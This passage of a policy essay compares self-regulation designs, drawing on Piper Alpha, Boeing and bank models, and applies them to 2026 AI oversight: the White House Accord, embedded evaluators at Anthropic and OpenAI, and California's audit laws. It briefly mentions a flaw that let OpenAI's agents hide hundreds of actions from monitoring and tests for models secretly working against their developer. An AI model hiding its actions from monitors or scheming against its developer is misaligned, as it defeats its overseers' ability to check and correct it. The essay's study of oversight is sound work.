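Meta-regulation is the broadest of the three designs. Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, argued in *The Open Corporation* (2002) that regulators should judge a company's whole system for governing itself, including whether senior managers are committed to it, whether staff have the skills they need, and whether the company learns from its failures. She also wanted workers, customers and neighbours to be able to challenge the company's decisions, so that self-regulation wasn't settled privately between managers and officials.

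| Design | What the company must do | What the regulator checks | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced self-regulation | Write its own rules and police them | The rules in advance, and the independence of the compliance group | Breaking an approved rule, or hiding that managers overruled the group |
| Management-based regulation | Study its hazards and make a plan | The planning, and often whether the company follows the plan | Having no adequate plan or, under some laws, not following it |
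| Meta-regulation | Govern itself well and show how | The whole system for finding and correcting problems | Depends on the law; a poor system may increase the company's liability |

The boundaries between these regulatory designs are loose. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash call a government that uses management-based regulation a "meta-regulator". Many schemes also combine the designs, as Britain's offshore oil rules do.

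### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 gas escaped and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental ran in the North Sea. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift, unaware of this, started the pump. Occidental had a permit system to prevent that mistake, but staff routinely ignored parts of it.

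A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, thought such inspections were too superficial to test how well a company managed safety.

In his 1990 report, Cullen criticised the existing regulations for imposing solutions when they should have set objectives. Some were out of date, and they could discourage better designs. He also saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of safety more generally. An operator couldn't learn from a rule about one piece of equipment how a leak, a fire and a blocked escape route might combine on its own platform. Hazardous factories on land already had to submit safety reports, and he wanted something similar offshore.

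Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case, a documented argument that its platform is safe enough to run. He thought its main purpose was for the company to satisfy itself that its operations were safe, and that convincing the regulator came second. He also wanted to keep some specific rules. On his recommendation, the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also oversaw oil production, to HSE, the workplace safety inspectorate.

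Regulations passed in 1992 put the plan into effect. An operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, assess the risks and show that it has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also describe how it manages safety and audits its own system. The case also covers a refuge where the crew can survive a fire long enough to escape. The operator must show how long the refuge would last, which means working out which fires could reach it.

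HSE's specialists examine the argument and can demand more evidence. An operator can't run a platform without an accepted case. Inspectors then visit to check that the operator is following the case, which it must revise when the platform changes significantly. The operator remains responsible for safety after HSE accepts the case. This is much like AISI's refusal to call any system safe, except that HSE can stop the platform from operating.

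Britain's offshore industry has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. That is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were rare before then too, and seeing one gave every operator reason to be more careful. HSE's inspections between 2004 and 2007 also found that many operators had let important safety equipment deteriorate, even though HSE had accepted their safety cases.

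A safety case can itself lead a firm to stop looking for dangers. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case that should have revealed the danger. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident for the government, found in 2009 that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption.

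### What firms did with their plans and promises

A Massachusetts law required companies to plan how they could use fewer toxic chemicals but left them free to ignore the plan. Even so, in a survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Some had probably overlooked worthwhile changes until they had to plan. But the figure is self-reported, and it would include a facility that carried out only one small project.

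Fourteen US states adopted management-based regulations in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country to compare plants that were subject to these laws with plants that weren't. Plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to take steps that prevented pollution at its source. This is good evidence that the firms made extra effort, since the laws didn't specify which changes to make. However, the states that adopted the laws may have differed in other ways, and their plants may have been under other pressures to clean up.

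*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in when states adopted their programmes, and also finds strong evidence that the programmes can affect toxic releases. Both studies rely on plants' self-reported figures. An earlier version of the second study notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that has just promised to cut pollution may be tempted to report a cut it did not make.

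*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines companies' promises to regulate themselves. It studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had joined a federal scheme that reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment to police themselves if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

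These results suggest that outside scrutiny supports a company's own efforts, but that promises made under threat are less reliable. They fit Frey and Jegen's view that supervision can both discipline people and reduce their motivation. They also support starting at the bottom of the pyramid, provided the regulator watches closely from the start.

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation worked worst at the facilities where the public needed it most. Short and Toffel concluded that it could not replace traditional enforcement. Regulators tend to watch some companies more closely for their own reasons, so closer scrutiny may not explain all of the difference. Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted in *Management-Based Strategies* that there were relatively few empirical studies of such designs, which left little research to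 compare with these findings.

### Banks' own models and Boeing's own inspectors

Under Basel II, regulators placed similar trust in banks that used their own risk models. These banks estimated how likely their borrowers were to default, and the estimates helped determine how much capital the banks needed. Britain's FSA also relied heavily on banks' managers. It later said it had believed that they were better placed than a regulator to judge the risks in their business.

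In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed to cover losses on its loans. This reduced the amount it needed, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock ran out of funding before it suffered large losses on its loans, so the models weren't the main cause of its collapse. But the FSA had examined how the bank measured the risk of loan losses, and the bank then announced a higher dividend shortly before it ran out of funding.

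*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German banks by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, shows more directly what banks did with their models. The estimates banks gave regulators understated actual default rates by half to one percentage point. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risks they understated, which suggests that they knew the real risk and used that knowledge to set prices but not to protect themselves. Braithwaite had found something similar in drug companies, which kept one kind of record to establish who was at fault and another to obscure this from outsiders.

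The legal scholar Julia Black argued in *Paradoxes and Failures* (2012) that regulators before the financial crisis had relied on firms' internal controls without making sure that firms had the ability and the will to run them well. Supervision was too light to create either. This is a serious objection to meta-regulation, because almost any bank will say yes if an official asks only whether it has a risk system.

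American aviation is another example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it lets some Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, do much of the work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

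In 2020, a House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

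Under Braithwaite's arrangement, the compliance group works for the company and government inspectors check it from outside, whereas Boeing's authorised employees were doing the government's checking themselves. A Boeing manager could treat these employees' signatures as FAA approval, while an FAA official could assume that the people who knew the aircraft best had examined it. Each side might then rely on the other, as Schuett feared two teams would, even though only one group of employees was doing the checking.

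Boeing's engineers also had to meet a schedule while competing with Airbus, and might have made the same mistakes even if the FAA had checked everything itself. But Congress evidently thought the arrangement mattered, because in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose for this work and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

### Regulators' skill and willingness to punish

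Defenders of these designs can reply that the FSA and the FAA adopted only the easier half of them. Ayres and Braithwaite had argued that companies regulate themselves well only when the government can punish them severely if they don't. Coglianese and Lazer likewise thought their approach would succeed only if government could detect neglect often enough, or punish it heavily enough, to deter it. Where companies have little reason of their own to plan or to follow a plan, officials must also be able to judge whether the company's evidence supports the plan. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had a few dozen staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees were authorised to act for the FAA.

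This reply is fair, and the evidence from the Clean Air Act supports it. But governments often choose these designs because they lack staff or expertise. Coglianese and Lazer say one possible advantage of the designs is that they ease a shortage of enforcement resources. A regulator that can't write good rules for an industry may not be able to recognise a bad plan either. In 2002 GAO reported that the Department of Agriculture's inspectors, who were present in every meat plant, typically lacked the technical training to judge the companies' food safety plans.

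The shortage of staff should matter less in AI because there are so few frontier developers, but the plans would be harder to judge. HSE's specialists could draw on established knowledge of how gas burns and steel weakens, whereas much of an AI developer's safety argument would depend on tests that its own researchers had recently invented.

The defenders' reply could also become an excuse, since after any failure somebody can say the regulator was too weak. Researchers could test the reply by comparing companies that must follow the same planning law but face inspectors with different training. In the meat industry, they could compare contamination in plants whose inspectors had studied microbiology with contamination in similar plants whose inspectors had not. If skilled inspectors made no difference, the fault would probably lie in the law's design.

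## Embedded evaluators and new audit rules for AI developers

In the second half of 2026, AI developers gave outsiders more access to their offices, and American states passed laws on AI audits. Most of these arrangements leave the safety work to the company and have someone else examine it, much as Braithwaite proposed in 1982, but few include the penalties he thought such a system needed. Their effect on a developer's own effort should depend on who has to do the internal work, the rewards for a good result and the penalties for a bad one.

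### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, and each company promised four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
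2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord leaves the internal work with the company. Its order of layers is also sounder than the one Arndorfer and Minto proposed for banks, because they put outsiders last, whereas the Accord puts the company's own directors there.

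The weak point is the phrase "as intended", because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer intends to monitor only a tenth of its agents' actions, and monitors that tenth properly. An evaluator who checks only whether the controls operate as intended will have nothing to report. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may help in time, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

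A company gets no legal protection from a good report and may face few consequences for a bad one. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and none of the four layers requires a company to publish what the evaluator finds. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did accept that it might make sense to turn their promises into law later.

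The Accord may still have had some effect. ITPro reported that OpenAI cited its commitments under the Accord when it announced its embedded evaluators in November. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised such evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, so OpenAI might have made the same agreements without the Accord.

### METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

Altman was matching a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to let independent evaluators work inside his company. On 18 September Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, check whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

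Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators who have no other significant business with developers. Accenture also makes money by helping companies and governments use AI, and it could lose some of that work if its findings deterred customers.

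By 15 October six METR staff had Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, as it could with both of METR's reviews earlier in the year, so a bad finding can now do it more harm.

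Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

Anthropic is less open with its other evaluators than with METR, which is the only one in the top of its three planned tiers of access. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has therefore kept the most control over an outside review of a danger for which its own evidence was thin. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

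Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This should help METR learn what insiders worry about. But staff who see METR's team as colleagues may also start leaving work to them that they wouldn't leave to a distant inspector.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at an AI developer will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A bigger team wouldn't necessarily solve the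 problem, since HBOS failed despite monthly meetings with its supervisor. But Krell's point still matters to whether outside review is sufficient, because Anthropic's managers may search less carefully themselves if they believe that METR has looked at everything.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI started with tighter restrictions. METR (2026) disclosed that in June OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

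OpenAI received a 61-page report on these flaws. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this. The exercise gave OpenAI useful information with little risk of embarrassment. That may be enough when a company already wants to fix its flaws, but outsiders can't tell whether it has fixed them.

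On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for longer assessments.

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI | Judging or helping |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Judging |
| METR | Search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that its own tests may have missed; assess its monitoring again | Judging |
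| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Judging the tests and helping to improve them |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training so that OpenAI's researchers can debug them | Mostly helping |

OpenAI said these assessments complement its own safety cases, in a passage quoted by Zvi. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining OpenAI, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's assessment is closer to the Fed's review of banks' planning than to its loss projections, because OpenAI must supply records supporting each claim. OpenAI could still be tempted to collect evidence for those four claims and neglect others.

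Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms are clearly better than the summer's. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

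Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access", and several researchers complained that these agreements fell short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

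Goodfire's work is different because OpenAI names its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the findings, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

A developer may have good reasons to hire such help, but it affects the company's own effort differently from evaluation. An evaluator who only reports a fault leaves the company to repair it. If Goodfire traces the fault and helps correct it, OpenAI needs fewer employees who can do that, and its managers may become less able to tell whether the work was good. Goodfire would also be poorly placed to evaluate a training run it had helped debug. For the same reason, American auditors are not allowed to design the financial controls they test.

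### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

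OpenAI disputes their account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what they had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

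KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three warned their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. The three have an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees may decide to say nothing if they know that talking to METR can lead to dismissal but don't know what the rule was or how the three broke it.

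The terms of the November agreements make this more important. The safety directors whom Braithwaite watched at coal mines could speak to an inspector privately. An OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list can contact Apollo's team, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise the matter in confidence. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. In October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be closer to the arrangement at the mines.

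### What an audit earns under the new laws

Under an early version of California's SB 813, private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise, according to the versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

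The earlier model of a firm's choice shows how certification can weaken a firm's own search for flaws. Suppose a tester catches a fifth of the flaws the firm misses, being caught costs the firm 150, and the certificate cuts the firm's own loss from an escaped flaw from 100 to 50. The firm then finds 58% of flaws instead of 92%, and the share that escape rises from about 7% to 33%. These numbers are invented, and a strict certifier could prevent some of the damage by demanding good safety work before certifying anything. But the firm would still have much less reason to look for dangers that the certifier hadn't thought of.

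Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker law on 9 September 2026. The final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can mention its audit in court but must still defend its own conduct. The state will designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations and must declare that its criteria do not endorse any AI model. The Dodd-Frank Act treated credit ratings in much the same way.

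According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the bill's sponsor had hoped verification would give companies "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. Companies got less legal clarity than the sponsor wanted. Mondaq calls the exact meaning of the court provision unclear but suggests that a court may count an audit in the developer's favour. An audit that listed faults the company had not fixed could presumably help the other side.

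The legislature also dropped a useful idea. The July version of SB 813 would have created a minimum standard and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The advanced standard might have given developers a reason to go beyond the minimum, which TEPCO did not do at Fukushima.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029 they must register before auditing the internal controls that state law requires for AI systems. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who had important responsibility for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must state whether the company followed its own safety standards, which Gomez and colleagues had found hardly anyone outside the companies was checking. The reports must also describe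 the audit's limitations, which should make it harder for a manager to treat a narrow audit as sufficient.

Illinois went further in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. If audits are compulsory, a developer cannot refuse outsiders who would make it work harder. A bad finding may also have worse consequences for the developer if it is reported to an overseer who can act on it.

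The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with who does what inside a company. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning oversight, ownership, monitoring and internal assurance of the gravest risks to particular people or bodies, and to giving them enough resources. They also commit to having independent outsiders test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing the code helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act but isn't conclusive proof.

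### California's next proposals

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up the new system. California must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set up the register of auditors by 1 December that year. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require outside auditors to work on site at frontier developers and verify the developers' safety documents.

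The governor's announcement mentioned a more drastic option, having independent third parties write the developers' safety plans. But the questions it listed for the experts were about verifying the documents that companies file, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) shows. If outsiders wrote the plan, a manager could truthfully say that it belonged to somebody else, and the state would have created the attitude that the Robens committee complained about.

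Anthropic had proposed a better division of labour in June. The developer would write a risk report, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and state any disagreement with its main claims. The developer would have to do the analysis itself, because the evaluator would need a report to review.

In recommendations released on 18 November, the experts called for the state to set baseline standards for all developers and to require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would write their own procedures for containing a dangerous model, and outsiders would verify them. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down. That power would give California the severe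 sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite thought self-regulation needed, but because it is reserved for emergencies, it would do little about ordinary neglect. The experts also want to extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

These are only recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass new laws to put most of them into effect. Developers could aim only to meet the state standards, as TEPCO did with the accepted method, unless they also have a duty to look for dangers the standards omit.

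### Who should choose and pay the auditor

SB 813 lets the audited company pay its auditor a market rate, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition rules out the crudest corruption, but an auditor who displeases a client may still lose next year's contract. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this its main objection to nearly all current plans for private verification. (The essay also reports that SB 813 failed, but only its liability shield failed.) The experiment in Gujarat supports the objection, since auditors there reported more truthfully when the plants neither chose nor paid them.

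Defenders of private verification answer that government officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that competition will keep verifiers' methods up to date. But competition also pushes auditors to give their customers what they want. Miles Brundage, who now runs a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that insurers, investors and businesses that buy AI models could pressure developers to hire auditors. These groups would want to know about faults, while a developer that only needs a certificate might prefer not to know.

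Evaluators still face some pressure when developers don't pay them. METR takes no money from developers, yet Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Evaluators need access, and developers currently decide who gets it. The California experts suggested that state officials could license auditors, assign them to developers, and revoke the licences of those who aren't independent enough. That would deal with the pressure from both payment and access, though there are few qualified evaluators to assign.

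*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to judge the developer's safety work honestly. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, a fair annual premium is $20 million. If better safeguards halve that chance, the premium falls to $10 million, so the developer benefits from them before any accident happens.

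This works only if the insurer can tell whether a developer's safeguards are good. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same $20 million. An insured developer would then have less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, because the insurer would pay for an accident.

Insurers are withdrawing from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. They lack records of how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, which they need to set prices. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, which might eventually supply these records. It also wants governments to license independent verifiers, so under its plan insurance would need outside audits as well.

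Insurers also couldn't pay for the worst disasters. CSIS wants Congress to prepare public financial support for these, modelled on the American law on nuclear accidents. Such support may be the only way to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but it would also let the developer and its insurer ignore part of the cost of the harm when deciding how much safety work to do.
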